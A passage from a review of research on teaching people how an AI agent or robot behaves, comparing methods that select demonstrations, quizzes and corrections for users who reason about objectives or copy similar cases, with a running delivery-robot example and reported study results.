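$\theta^*$ is the true objective, and $\lambda_c$ stays at zero until further examples hardly change the user's belief in $\theta^*$. With this bonus, the best model beat the random situations (p = 0.049), while random situations selected to cover every strategy did not (p = 0.159). The first result is only just significant, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

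Still, the need for coverage is a problem for the IRL assumption, because a user who reasons only about objectives would not need an example of each strategy once she knew the weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn the policy directly, or may first guess the car's strategy and then fill in the details.

### The fewest demonstrations

The minimum information a perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learner would need is a useful starting point for asking how people learn. How much a demonstration reveals can depend heavily on where it starts. In Brown and Niekum's example, a grid of six cells with one grey cell, one route avoids the grey cell but leaves open the possibility that grey is no worse than white. A route from another corner conveys as much about the reward weights as the whole policy does.

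An earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes repeatedly picks the demonstration that most reduces the volume of possible weights, until little volume is left. Brown and Niekum found that it can stop too early when two routes tie. Suppose the user knows neither the penalty for mud, $m$, nor the penalty for the stairs. The robot can cross two mud cells or take a dry route that is six moves longer, and it demonstrates both because they are equally good. She can conclude that $m$ is exactly 3. The remaining possibilities form a line on a graph with the mud penalty on one axis and the stairs penalty on the other. A line has no area, so the algorithm stops, although she still knows nothing about the stairs penalty.

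Brown and Niekum's own algorithm works with the constraints instead of the volume:

1. Translate every possible demonstration into constraints on the weights.
2. Delete each constraint that follows from the others.
3. Add the demonstration that covers the most remaining constraints, and repeat until none are left.

Of the four mud constraints, $m > 2$ and $m < 4$ follow from the tighter pair, so the second step removes them. The algorithm then selects the two demonstrations with three mud cells and never shows one with a single mud cell. Those two demonstrations are enough for a machine, but a person would have to notice that 9 points of mud is slightly worse than eight extra moves and slightly better than ten.

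### From easy to difficult

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that people could take in such examples all at once. One of their tasks also has a delivery robot for which a mud cell is as bad as three moves. They start with the demonstrations that Brown and Niekum's algorithm selects and use the rest of the budget for easier ones:

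1. For every possible demonstration, measure the range of weights that it leaves open. A small range means that the demonstration is informative, and probably hard to understand.
2. Sort the demonstrations into six groups by this measure and take candidates from every second group.
3. Among the candidates, prefer those that look most like the neighbouring demonstration, so that the change in the robot's behaviour has a visible cause. Then prefer those with the least clutter, such as mud that is nowhere near the route.
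4. Show the demonstrations in order from easy to difficult.

For the delivery robot, this would put the single mud cells before the rows of three. The first pair leaves $m$ in a range 2 points wide, and the second narrows the range to about 0.67 points.

The 162 participants across two experiments knew which features mattered but not their weights. Simple shapes and colours stood in for things like mud so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. After watching the demonstrations, they tried to draw the best route in new layouts. The same measure of difficulty predicted their results well. They found the best route in 89% of the easy tests, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the difficult ones.

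The measure was much less useful for choosing which demonstrations to show. People who saw only the most informative demonstrations, by this measure, got 61% of the tests right, compared with 67% for those who saw the least informative ones. The difference was not significant, but people also rated the demonstrations in the first group as the least informative. These groups saw only two or three demonstrations per task, which may be too few for people who benefit from repetition.

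The order of the demonstrations made almost no difference either, with nearly identical scores for easy to difficult and difficult to easy. People who saw only difficult demonstrations did better on the difficult tests than those who went from easy to difficult (46% against 34%), but they may have been copying from similar layouts rather than reasoning about objectives. Visual design had a clearer benefit. On difficult tests, 45% of routes were correct after simple demonstrations that resembled each other, against 31% after cluttered and dissimilar ones, although people found the simple ones more puzzling.

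### Choosing against the route the user expects

Lee and colleagues suspected that they had measured informativeness against the wrong alternatives. The standard calculation changes one action in the agent's route and then lets the agent continue as usual, but a person is more likely to compare the whole route with the one she expected.

The delivery robot shows how the two can differ. Suppose it crosses a single mud cell when the dry route is six moves longer. In the standard calculation, the robot takes one step along the dry route and then decides what to do next. Going back and crossing the mud now loses 1 point less than continuing, so it turns around. This alternative has two extra moves and the same mud cell, so comparing it with the robot's actual route gives no information about $m$. But a user who thinks that the robot never enters mud expects it to take the full dry route. For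 her, the demonstration shows that $m$ is less than 6.

In the 2022 study, Lee and colleagues therefore generate the alternatives from the user's possible beliefs:

1. Start with a range of weights that the user might have in mind, such as all those in which moves are costly.
2. Draw several sets of weights from this range. For each set, compute the route she would expect in every possible layout.
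3. Compare these routes with the robot's actual routes to get constraints on the weights.
4. Show the demonstration that reduces the range the most, update the range, and repeat.

In the main example, the robot first takes a short detour around mud and then does not take a long one, because a user who has just learned that the robot avoids mud may overestimate how far it will go to do so.

The researchers combined this method with teaching in stages, first about mud and moves, then about recharging and moves, and finally about all three. They tested each method alone and both together on 216 people in four groups, and excluded four people with unusually poor results. The table shows how often each group found the best route.

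| Alternatives used to select demonstrations | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Difficult tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One changed action | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One changed action | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Routes the user might expect | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Routes the user might expect | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Across both ways of introducing features, the new method raised the score on difficult tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) and lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). It made no significant difference overall. The drop on easy tests occurred only when people had to learn about all the features at once, but those who got the new method with a gradual introduction reported more mental effort than any other group.

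Lee and colleagues think the first demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. In a later summary of his research, *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) argues for balancing how informative a demonstration is against how hard it is to understand. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025), by other researchers, criticises importance scores for ignoring what people already believe, and proposes selecting demonstrations with a model of how the user's beliefs about the reward change.

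### Users who copy instead

All of these methods assume that the user reasons about objectives. She might instead look for the most similar case she has seen and expect the agent to do the same thing. This is imitation learning (IL), which doesn't require knowing the agent's objectives. Lage and colleagues compared the two kinds of user, first in simulations and then with people.

Their simulated IRL user infers a reward function from the summary and uses it to plan. Their simulated IL user treats states as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar states, and spreads the known actions along the links. To extract summaries suited to the IRL user, they adapted Brown and Niekum's algorithm to a fixed budget. For the IL user, they greedily searched for the examples that most reduced her errors on the other states.

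The experiments used three tasks: a 9-by-9 grid with rewards that depend on tile colour, a small Pac-Man game, and the HIV treatment simulator, in which the agent uses six measurements to decide whether to give each of two drugs. The imitation learning (IL) model of the user predicted the agent best in Pac-Man and the HIV task, while the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) model did so in the grid. With few exceptions, each model predicted best when given a summary made for that model.

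Users could predict far less accurately from a summary made for a different kind of user. In the grid, a simulated IRL user correctly predicted 91% of the remaining states from the summary that Lage and colleagues later showed to people, but only 20% from the summary for IL users. An IL user's accuracy fell from 63% to 24% with the wrong summary. In the HIV task, the wrong summary reduced the IRL user's accuracy from 91% to 44%, but the IL user's only from 89% to 76%.

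In the human study, 147 people on Mechanical Turk each saw one summary for either the grid or the HIV task, then predicted the agent's action in nine new states. Lage and colleagues disguised the disease and the drugs. The table compares people with the simulated users on the same nine questions.

| Task | Summary made for | Simulated IL user | Simulated IRL user | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV (guessing: 25%) | IL users | 67% | 33% | 45% |
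| HIV | IRL users | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid (guessing: 20%) | IL users | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | IRL users | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the summary for imitation learning (IL) users. This fits how they described their reasoning, as 78% said they had looked for similar cases and only one person mentioned what the treatment was supposed to achieve. In the grid, the two summaries worked equally well. 27% of people described reasoning about objectives, 15% described copying, and the other answers were too vague to classify.

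In the grid task, participants who described reasoning about the agent's objectives got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described copying the agent. This does not prove that reasoning about objectives is better for everyone, because the groups had only 20 and 11 people, and the more attentive participants may have been the ones who worked out the objective. Even the participants who described reasoning about objectives did no better with the summary made for people who use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

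Lage and colleagues also chose summaries and questions for which a mismatch mattered in the simulations. The results therefore show that a mismatch can hurt people's predictions, but not how often it would. In the HIV task, one summary showed separate patients and the other showed short sequences of treatment, so part of the difference might come from the format.

Neither simulated user closely matched real people. Some participants in the grid task thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only the colour of the tiles mattered. In the HIV task, some compared the height of the bars in the charts and others compared the overall shape, so a designer who correctly assumes that people copy similar cases can still be wrong about which cases look similar to them.

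### A new junction

For example, suppose both users have seen the delivery robot's short and long detour cases, and the robot now has two mud cells ahead, with a dry route four moves longer. The IRL user knows that $m$ is more than 2, so two mud cells add more than 4 points and the robot will go around them. If the IL user judges similarity by the number of mud cells and the length of the detour, the closest case is the long detour, which has one mud cell fewer and the same four extra moves. The robot went through the mud there, so she wrongly expects it to do so again.

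The next table adds two junctions and an IL user who has seen only the two demonstrations with three mud cells, which are the most informative for an IRL user.

| New junction | Robot and IRL user | IL user who saw single mud cells | IL user who saw rows of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mud cell, dry route 6 moves longer | Through the mud | Through the mud | Around (wrong) |
| 2 mud cells, dry route 4 moves longer | Around | Through the mud (wrong) | Around |
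| 2 mud cells, dry route 8 moves longer | Through the mud | Through the mud | Around (wrong) |

The IRL user is right every time with either pair. The IL user does worse with the pair that would teach an IRL user more. Correcting her mistakes one by one is slow. If we add the second junction to the single-cell pair, she gets that junction right but now gets the third junction wrong, because the new example has become its closest match.

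The IL user has the advantage when no objective explains what the agent does. When she sees the faulty robot turn left at every gate, she expects it to keep doing so, while an IRL user might invent a penalty that makes turning left worthwhile.

### When one summary serves both

The single-cell pair is a reasonable summary for both users in a yard where mud cells never come in rows, because the IRL user gets tight enough bounds and the IL user always has a close match. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) reports a search for summaries that work for both kinds of user, using simulations with slightly different settings.

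In Pac-Man and the HIV task, some summaries made for one type of user, IL or IRL, worked fairly well for the other. In Pac-Man, a summary for IRL users helped the IL user more with two-step trajectories than with longer ones. In the HIV task, trajectories of two or three steps helped the IL user more than trajectories of four. One likely reason is that, with a fixed number of states, shorter trajectories show more separate situations and so give the IL user more cases to copy. Of two summaries for IL users in the HIV task, the IRL user did better with the one built on the assumption that an example also tells the user something about more distant states.

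In the grid, they found no summary that worked for both. The main paper suggests that an IL user finds the grid hard because she lacks important spatial information. The agent may be heading for a valuable tile several steps away, so two places that look alike up close can require different moves.

### Choosing a user model

The designer should first check whether any objective explains the policy. Suppose a hand-coded version of the robot takes four extra moves to avoid a mud cell in one yard but crosses one to save two moves in another. If $m$ is the cost of crossing a mud cell, the first choice requires $m$ to be more than 4 and the second requires it to be less than 2, so no mud cost fits both. Either the designer has left out a feature, such as a heavier parcel, or the robot has no consistent objective. If she can't find a missing feature, she should select examples for an imitation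 learning (IL) user.

The choice of examples should also depend on what the users know. To reason from an objective, they have to know the features and foresee the effects of actions. Most people can do this for a robot in a yard but not for a drug acting on an unfamiliar disease, which may be why so many participants copied similar cases in the HIV task. Lage and colleagues suspect that familiarity matters, and the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues also suggests this. Of the comments that Lee and colleagues classified, 32% described reasoning about objectives in the experiment with two or three demonstrations per task, compared with 68% in the experiment with five. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed, and the introduction had explained the features and how they affect the reward to all participants. Such instructions may also encourage people to reason about objectives,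 as 15 of 25 participants mainly did in Narayan's *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025).

Testing a few users is better than relying on these patterns. The most useful questions are ones where the two models predict different answers. After showing users the short and long detours, the designer can ask what the robot will do when the dry route around two mud cells is four moves longer. An IRL user will say that the robot goes around, and the IL user described above will say that it goes through. One answer could be a guess, so she needs several such questions. She should also ask people to explain their answers, in case they are comparing features she hasn't thought of.

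If the users turn out to be a mixture, or if she can't test them, she can look for the summary that does best with whichever user it suits least:

$$\max_{T:\,|T| = k}\; \min_{M \in \{\text{IRL},\, \text{IL}\}} \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big)$$

This is the problem of choosing a summary $T$ for a user model $M$, except that the summary now has to work for both models. In the table of new junctions, the IL user makes two correct predictions out of three with the single-cell pair and one with the other pair. The IRL user gets all three right either way, so the formula selects the single-cell pair. If the designer knows that most users are of one kind, an average weighted by the number of users of each kind makes more sense than the worst case.

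Examples chosen in advance may not suit a person for long. In Lee and colleagues' 2021 experiments, four of the 15 people who left several comments seemed to switch between reasoning about the agent's objectives and copying its behaviour. Lage and colleagues also saw different people use different methods on the same task, and they favour involving users in selecting examples.

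## Teaching with questions, quizzes and feedback

A designer can let users ask questions instead of guessing what they believe. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed a system that describes a robot's policy and answers questions from people who work with the robot. Qian and Unhelkar credit them with a practical way to answer the question "in which states does the agent perform this action?" If a user asks when the delivery robot moves right, a complete list could contain dozens of states. A description such as "when it is carrying a parcel and the drop-off is to its right" is much more useful. The system works with hand-written control rules and with learned policies, including neural networks, and Hayes and Shah report that it helps non-experts diagnose faults.

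PolicyExplainer, the system presented in *Why?* (2021), uses pictures to answer why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another, and when it takes a certain action. In a controlled study, people preferred these pictures to computer-generated text. The pictures also increased trust in the agent's decisions, even among healthcare specialists, though more trust is only good if the agent deserves it. Neither result shows that people could predict the agent better.

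Other questions concern a sequence of events. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai and Amir, 2025) answers these with video clips of the agent at work. According to an earlier version of the paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), a domain expert first defines the terms that users can choose from drop-down menus. The program then translates a user's choices into a formal specification and searches a library of recorded runs for matching clips.

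The specifications use temporal logic, which has symbols for the order of events. For example, if $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later point", a query for runs in which the delivery robot collects a parcel and then enters mud would be

$$\mathbf{F}\,(\text{collects parcel} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{enters mud})$$

A finite automaton can check a run against this query one step at a time. It waits for the parcel, then for the mud, and reports a match if it finds both. In Amitai and Amir's user studies, people could understand and write queries with the menus, and the tool helped them identify faulty behaviour.

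| Question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent do in this state? | There is one mud cell ahead and the dry route is four moves longer. What does it do? | An action |
| In which states does it do this? | When does it enter mud? | A description of the states |
| Why did it do this and not that? | Why didn't it go around? | A reason, or a comparison with the alternative |
| When does this sequence of events happen? | When does it collect a parcel and then enter mud? | Clips from recorded runs |

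Even a good answer can mislead the user. If the library contains no clip of the robot entering mud, she may conclude that it never does, but the clip may be missing only because the recordings are too short. The menus also don't let her ask about anything the expert left out.

### AI Teacher

Qian and Unhelkar's AI Teacher lets users request examples but also selects some itself, because users don't ask about mistakes they are unaware of.

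To select examples, AI Teacher represents the user's belief as probabilities over a list of candidate policies. After an example in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(e) \propto \pi_e(a \mid s)\, b(e)$$

Here $b(e)$ is how strongly the user believes in candidate $e$ before the example, and $\pi_e(a \mid s)$ is the probability that $e$ would take the action shown. If that probability is zero, the example eliminates the candidate. AI Teacher then estimates the user's knowledge as $\sum_e b'(e)K_e$, where $K_e$ is the share of states in which candidate $e$ agrees with the agent's real policy.

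AI Teacher uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for a good sequence of examples. The root of the tree is the user's current belief. Each branch is an example she might see next, and leads to the belief she would then hold. The search repeatedly follows a promising path, adds a new example at its end, simulates what would come after, and uses the result to revise its estimate of each example's value on the path. It can find examples that help only in combination, such as the short and long detours. AI Teacher presents each five-step trajectory as a lesson.

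Qian and Unhelkar suggest getting candidate policies by surveying users, learning from users' demonstrations of what they expect the agent to do, or generating different reward functions. They chose the last option and made the candidates by rearranging the weights of the true reward function.

The delivery robot's penalties are 1 for a move, 3 for mud and 20 for the stairs, and rearranging them gives six candidates. In four of them, the robot in situation (a) would choose to fall down the stairs, because a fall ends the run and adds fewer penalty points than walking on. Few people would expect this, but showing the robot walking past the stairs counts as great progress because it eliminates all four. Showing the short detour then eliminates the only other wrong candidate, so according to the model the user now knows the policy perfectly.

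A real user who has seen these two examples may well think that the robot avoids the stairs and never enters mud. No candidate has both a very high penalty for mud and a high penalty for the stairs, so nothing leads AI Teacher to show her the long detour. She could still learn about it by asking, which is a good reason to combine the two kinds of instruction.

### Did the combination help?

Qian and Unhelkar first tested AI Teacher's choice of examples on simulated users. When these users fitted its model of users, AI Teacher did better than choosing examples by importance scores, choosing them at random, or using Huang and colleagues' method, which selects examples to reveal the agent's objective. It still improved the simulated users' knowledge when they didn't fit the model.

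In the experiment with people, 24 participants each learned the policies of three robots: the rescue robot, then the navigation robot, then the recycling robot. Each participant used a different form of teaching for each robot, and had 25 instructions every time:

- **Direct:** all 25 came from the method by Huang and colleagues.
- **Custom:** the participant chose every state.
- **Hybrid:** the participant divided the 25 between AI Teacher's lessons and states of her own.

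Everyone then predicted the robot's action in 20 states, half random and half chosen by the researchers, and ranked the robot's objectives. Their predictions scored 75% on average, which is high after so few examples.

People scored higher with the hybrid than with direct instruction for all three robots, averaging 90% against 68% for the recycling robot. But the form of teaching had no significant overall effect on predictions (p = 0.17) or on the ranking of objectives (p = 0.22). The researchers balanced the order of the three forms, so only eight people used each form with each robot.

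People in the direct condition couldn't ask questions, and they also saw examples from a different algorithm. If the difference is real, it may be due to the questions, to AI Teacher's lessons or to both.

The custom condition helps to separate these explanations, because its participants had no lessons and did about as well as those in the hybrid condition. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that users may be better than AI Teacher's model at identifying what they don't know. This is promising for systems that only answer questions, but the study encouraged people to ask by giving them 25 questions to use up and a test afterwards.

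The three forms of teaching had a just significant effect on people's opinion of the learning experience (p = 0.049). In the final survey, 92% rated their own examples as important for learning, and three-quarters wanted both kinds of instruction and control over the mix. AI Teacher also set quizzes, which 63% considered important. It never revealed the answers, but participants could use one of their instructions to check an answer.

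### Using quizzes to estimate beliefs

AI Teacher didn't use the quiz answers either, so two people with opposite misconceptions started with the same lessons. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, use the answers to personalise the examples. PPS (Personalized Policy Summarization) works in rounds:

1. Show the user a few states and ask what the robot will do in each.
2. Find the candidate policy that best explains all her answers to the quiz.
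3. Increase the estimate of her belief in that candidate.
4. Estimate how well she understands examples from the share of questions she has answered correctly so far.
5. Show a few examples, each selected to raise her belief in the true policy as much as possible, then start again.

A good question has different answers under different candidate beliefs. Suppose the user may think that a mud cell adds 1, 3 or 5 penalty points, with equal probability. The uncertainty is then $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If PPS asks about the stairs, all three beliefs lead to the same answer, so the uncertainty remains. If it asks about the short detour, only a user who thinks the penalty is 1 would go through the mud, so on average 0.67 bits remain. Asking about the long detour as well identifies the user's belief, provided that the user answers as someone with one of these three beliefs would.

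People guess and change their minds, so PPS doesn't fully trust a single quiz. With the setting that Qian and colleagues used, their formula for the third step simplifies to

$$b(\pi_i) \leftarrow \tfrac{2}{3}\,b(\pi_i) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathbb{1}[i = z]$$

where $z$ is the candidate that best explains the quiz. If the answers point to a mud cost of 1, the estimated belief in that cost rises from 33% to 56%. A second quiz with the same result raises it to 70%.

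These estimates determine which example comes next. A user might give a 70% probability to a mud cost of 1 and 15% each to 3 and 5. If she understands half of the examples she sees, the short detour raises her belief in the true cost, 3, from 15% to about 33%. The long detour raises it only to 16%, because it agrees with what she already expected. For a user who is equally confident that the cost is 5, the long detour raises belief in the true cost more than the short one does.

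### Examples that people may not understand

Earlier methods of this kind assumed that an example always gets through to the user. PPS includes a probability of comprehension, $p_c$, and weakens each update accordingly:

$$b(\pi_i \mid e) = p_c\,\Pr(\pi_i \mid e \text{ understood}) + (1 - p_c)\,b(\pi_i)$$

The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule with probability $p_c$ and otherwise keeps it the same. In our example, the short detour rules out a mud cost of 1 and the long detour rules out a mud cost of 5. The table starts from equal beliefs in all three costs and uses $p_c = 0.5$, also the starting value in PPS.

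| | Mud cost 1 | Mud cost 3 (true) | Mud cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any example | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Short detour, if she understands it | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| **Estimate after the short detour** | 17% | 42% | 42% |
| Long detour, if she understands it | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| **Estimate after the long detour** | 23% | 57% | 21% |

The first estimate for the true cost is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.333 \approx 0.42$, and the second is $0.5 \times 0.714 + 0.5 \times 0.417 \approx 0.57$. With full comprehension, the same two examples would raise the estimate to 1. PPS may therefore repeat a lesson, since showing both detours again raises the estimate to 0.75.

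Another advantage of PPS is that no example permanently rules out a candidate. If the user sees the short detour and still predicts in the next quiz that the robot will go straight through the mud, PPS can raise the probability it assigns to a cost of 1 again. An exact Bayesian model could not do this once it had set that probability to zero.

PPS's measure of comprehension is less convincing, because the share of correct answers reflects what the user believed beforehand as well as what she learned from the examples. In the basic algorithm, the first quiz comes before the first example. A user who got every question in it wrong would have a $p_c$ of zero, and the formula would predict that no example can change her mind. Unless the program sets a minimum, it would have no basis for choosing examples for her, even though she needs them most.

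PPS also uses the same $p_c$ for every example, although some are harder to understand than others. An example in which a robot avoids a large patch of mud is clearer than one in which it avoids a single penalty point.

### What people made of a written objective

PPS could estimate simulated users' beliefs acceptably after about three quizzes of four questions each. To test this with people, Qian and colleagues recruited 33 participants online and tried to give them known beliefs by describing a robot's objective in words. The description of the navigation robot was "The robot will go to the closest door but avoid door 4." The description of the rescue robot listed four tasks in order.

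After three quizzes, PPS identified the described policy for 12 people in the rescue task and a very similar one for another 7. In the navigation task, it identified the described policy for only 2 people and the most similar one for another 12.

Many participants had not absorbed the description, so these figures don't necessarily mean that PPS was wrong about them. Participants correctly answered an average of 9.09 out of 12 questions in the rescue task and 5.97 in the navigation task. If someone's answers didn't follow the description, PPS may have been right to attribute a different policy to them.

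Qian and colleagues conclude that a written objective is not enough and that people need examples. The navigation result supports this only in part, because the written objective left out a lot. The robot had to enter each door from a particular side, facing forwards. It also chose among its actions in a fixed order of preference, so if it had to move forward and turn left, it always moved forward first. A participant could understand the objective perfectly and still choose the wrong first action. Qian and colleagues suggest that some people may have needed more detail and that others may not have been paying attention.

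### A trial of personalised examples

Qian and colleagues then tested the complete method in person with 30 students, 15 in each group. Everyone first saw the same six examples of a robot's behaviour and took three quizzes. They then learned that the robot had received a software update that might have changed its behaviour. They saw three examples of the new policy, took two more quizzes and saw another three examples. PPS used the quiz answers when selecting examples for one group but not for the other.

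In the final test, participants predicted the robot's actions and chose what they would do themselves if they were working with it. They also ranked its objectives, deleting false ones and adding any that were missing. The personalised group scored higher on both kinds of question in both tasks. The scores for the questions about objectives were:

| Task | Same examples for everyone | Personalised examples |
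|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 71% | 86% |
| Rescue | 77% | 88% |

Qian and colleagues call this improvement significant but report no statistical test or p-value. The effect was in the same direction in both tasks. Both groups took quizzes, which was a good precaution because quizzes could help people learn even without personalised examples. The result needs repeating because each group had only 15 students.

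Participants also valued the quizzes, even though they never learned the right answers. They rated the quizzes' importance at 5.27 out of 7, compared with 6.20 for the examples. Given a free choice, 16 of the 30 would have spent three-quarters of their time on examples and the rest on questions.

### Beliefs outside the list

AI Teacher and PPS can only represent beliefs on their lists of candidates. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, avoid a fixed list by treating the user's belief as a distribution over all possible reward functions and drawing samples from it. They give an action a high score if it is likely under the true reward function but unlikely under the ones the user may have in mind:

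$$R_E(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(a \mid s, \tilde{R}_i)}$$

$R^*$ is the true reward function and $\tilde{R}_1, \dots, \tilde{R}_n$ are the $n$ samples. Suppose the robot always takes the best action, and two-thirds of the samples imply that the delivery robot will go around the mud at the short detour. The score for going around is then $1/(2/3) = 1.5$. Walking straight ahead on open floor scores 1, because every sample implies it. If only 30% of the samples implied the detour, its score would be 3.3.

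Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein then look for a sequence of actions with a high total score and use it as the demonstration. In simulations, their method reduced the loss from following the inferred policy and gave better estimates of the reward than the baselines. They have not yet tested it on people. They also compute the user's belief from the demonstrations by assuming that she reasons as a Bayesian, so they would need a quiz to find out whether a person reasons differently.

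### Testing, correcting and testing again

Neither AI Teacher nor PPS told users whether their quiz answers were right. In their 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues made corrections part of the teaching. They suspected that their previous method had lowered scores on easy tests because the lessons moved on before people had mastered the basics.

Their new method teaches one idea at a time. A lesson on mud, for example, has these steps:

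1. Show that the robot takes a short detour to avoid mud, which means that mud is costly.
2. Show that it doesn't take a long one, which limits how costly mud can be.
3. Ask the user to draw the robot's route in a new layout. The layout should look different from the demonstrations and contain distracting clutter, so that she can't just copy what she saw.
4. If her route is wrong, show it next to the right one.
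5. Give another demonstration of the idea she missed, then further tests with corrections until she gets one right.

The program also learns about the user's beliefs from each wrong answer. Suppose the test has two mud cells ahead and a dry route four moves longer. The robot goes around, since two mud cells add 6 points and the detour adds only 4. If the user draws a route through the mud, she seems to think that $2m < 4$, meaning each mud cell adds less than 2 points. The program shifts its estimate of her belief towards such values of $m$ and uses the new estimate to choose the next demonstration.

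The estimate consists of many possible sets of weights, called particles, each with a probability. After a demonstration or an answer, particles that agree with it remain equally plausible relative to each other. The others become exponentially less plausible the further they are from agreeing. Lee and colleagues also let the program restart the estimate if it receives strongly conflicting information, for example when a user fails a test on something she seemed to have learned.

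In their user study, the method reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the difference in reward between the best route and the one the person drew. At the short detour, walking through the mud has a regret of 1 point. Near misses add less regret than large mistakes, so regret can fall even when people predict no more routes correctly. For example, someone whose ten mistakes shrink from 3 points each to 1 point each has reduced her regret by two-thirds but still gets ten routes wrong.

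The program can also misinterpret a wrong answer. An imitation learner who copies the long detour would give the same wrong answer at the two mud cells without assuming any particular mud cost. Showing her a short detour again would address a mistake about cost that she never made. Asking her to explain her answer would reveal that she was copying the detour.

### Explaining answers and correcting mistakes

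Narayan tested whether such explanations also help people learn. Her thesis uses the same demonstrations and tests as Lee and colleagues. Everyone got the same set for each of two robots, but the order of the robots varied at random. She divided 39 online participants into three groups:

- The control group (14 people) drew the robot's route in each test.
- The self-explanation group (13) also wrote down their reasons.
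- The erroneous-example group (12) saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then drew and explained the right one.

All three groups saw the correct route after making a mistake. Narayan based the wrong routes on common errors in the earlier study, such as cutting through mud that the robot would have avoided. Classroom research had suggested that both exercises would help, and that the benefit of correcting errors might appear only later. She therefore tested people at the end of the lesson and again 24 to 36 hours later, when 30 of them returned.

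| Effect of the teaching condition on | Straight after the lesson | A day or so later | Change between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of best routes | p = 0.53 | p = 0.87 | p = 0.59 |
| Regret | p = 0.70 | p = 0.93 | p = 0.23 |

None of the differences was significant. Between the tests, the average number of best routes rose slightly in the two groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group. In the abstract, Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention. With 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, this pattern could easily be due to chance. Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

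Narayan acknowledges the small sample and estimates that a proper test needs at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40, so her results don't show that the exercises are useless. The exercises may have had little effect partly because some participants wrote very short or nonsensical explanations. In a pilot, people tended to rate a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If that is common, asking users which lessons helped will favour the ones that taught them least.

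The explanations are valuable as a record of how people reasoned. Two coders sorted 363 of them into five categories and agreed on 78% of the ones they both read. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.63, a moderate level. Narayan then classified each of the 25 people who had written explanations by their most frequent category:

| Main kind of explanation | People |
|---|---|
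| Features and their costs (as in inverse reinforcement learning) | 15 |
| The goal or the rules of the task | 4 |
| How confident or confused they felt | 3 |
| Earlier demonstrations (as in imitation learning) | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

People who mainly wrote about costs did better than most of the others on both tests. Narayan sees this as support for teaching methods that assume people reason about the agent's objective. But the imitation group had only two people, so her study provides little evidence about how the two kinds of reasoning compare. People who have worked out the costs also have more to say about them, so good understanding may have led people to write about costs, even if reasoning about costs also improved their understanding.

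### Practising with a real robot

A simulator only lets users ask about situations that its designer has included. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, Qian and Unhelkar used AI Teacher with a physical robot that sorts blocks by size into two bins. The robot prefers tall blocks to small ones and red to green. The task has about 80,000 ordinary states, but a real table can also hold objects that the robot's state description doesn't cover.

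All 24 participants could use a simulator, but only one of the two groups could also use the real robot. The test covered ordinary situations and unfamiliar ones, such as two objects in the same place, unexpected objects or different lighting.

| | Simulator only | Simulator and real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in ordinary situations | 97% | 100% |
| Correct in unfamiliar situations | 75% | 81% |
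| Examples seen in the simulator | 46.5 | 53.7 |
| Examples seen on the real robot | – | 10.2 |
| Total training time | 3.4 minutes | 13.5 minutes |

The simulator was enough for ordinary situations. In unfamiliar ones, people who had also used the real robot got about one more question right out of 15, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). They had also trained for four times as long and seen more examples, so even a clear difference would not have shown that the physical robot was responsible. Qian and Unhelkar suspect that the simulator-only group guessed well, since people naturally expect a robot to ignore unfamiliar objects.

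Participants still rated the real robot as important, at 6.21 out of 7 on average. In an earlier pilot with six people, participants said that the simulator gave them a quick idea of the policy, while the robot let them test its sensors and check that it behaved as in the simulator. This suggests that designers with limited time on the real robot could save it for questions they can't answer with the simulator. Some participants used the robot this way without prompting. One offered it a green packet of chewing gum and green marker pens in place of green blocks, and another put a shoe on the table.

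## Summarising a policy in rules, graphs and text

Examples leave the user to find the pattern in the agent's behaviour. A designer can instead describe the pattern in a rule, a graph or a paragraph of text. To do this, she sorts the agent's states into a few groups and describes how the agent moves between them. For the delivery robot, three groups might be enough:

$$\text{no parcel} \xrightarrow{\;\text{heads straight for the pick-up point}\;} \text{carrying} \xrightarrow{\;\text{heads straight for the drop-off}\;} \text{delivered}$$

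She could also write one sentence: "The robot collects the parcel and takes it to the drop-off, keeping out of the mud and off the stairs." Users who take these summaries literally make different mistakes:

| Situation, carrying a parcel | What the robot does | Prediction from the graph | Prediction from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the stairs | Walks on | Right | Right |
| Short detour around one mud cell | Takes the detour | Wrong | Right |
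| Long detour around one mud cell | Goes through the mud | Right | Wrong |
| Open floor | Goes straight on | Right | Right |
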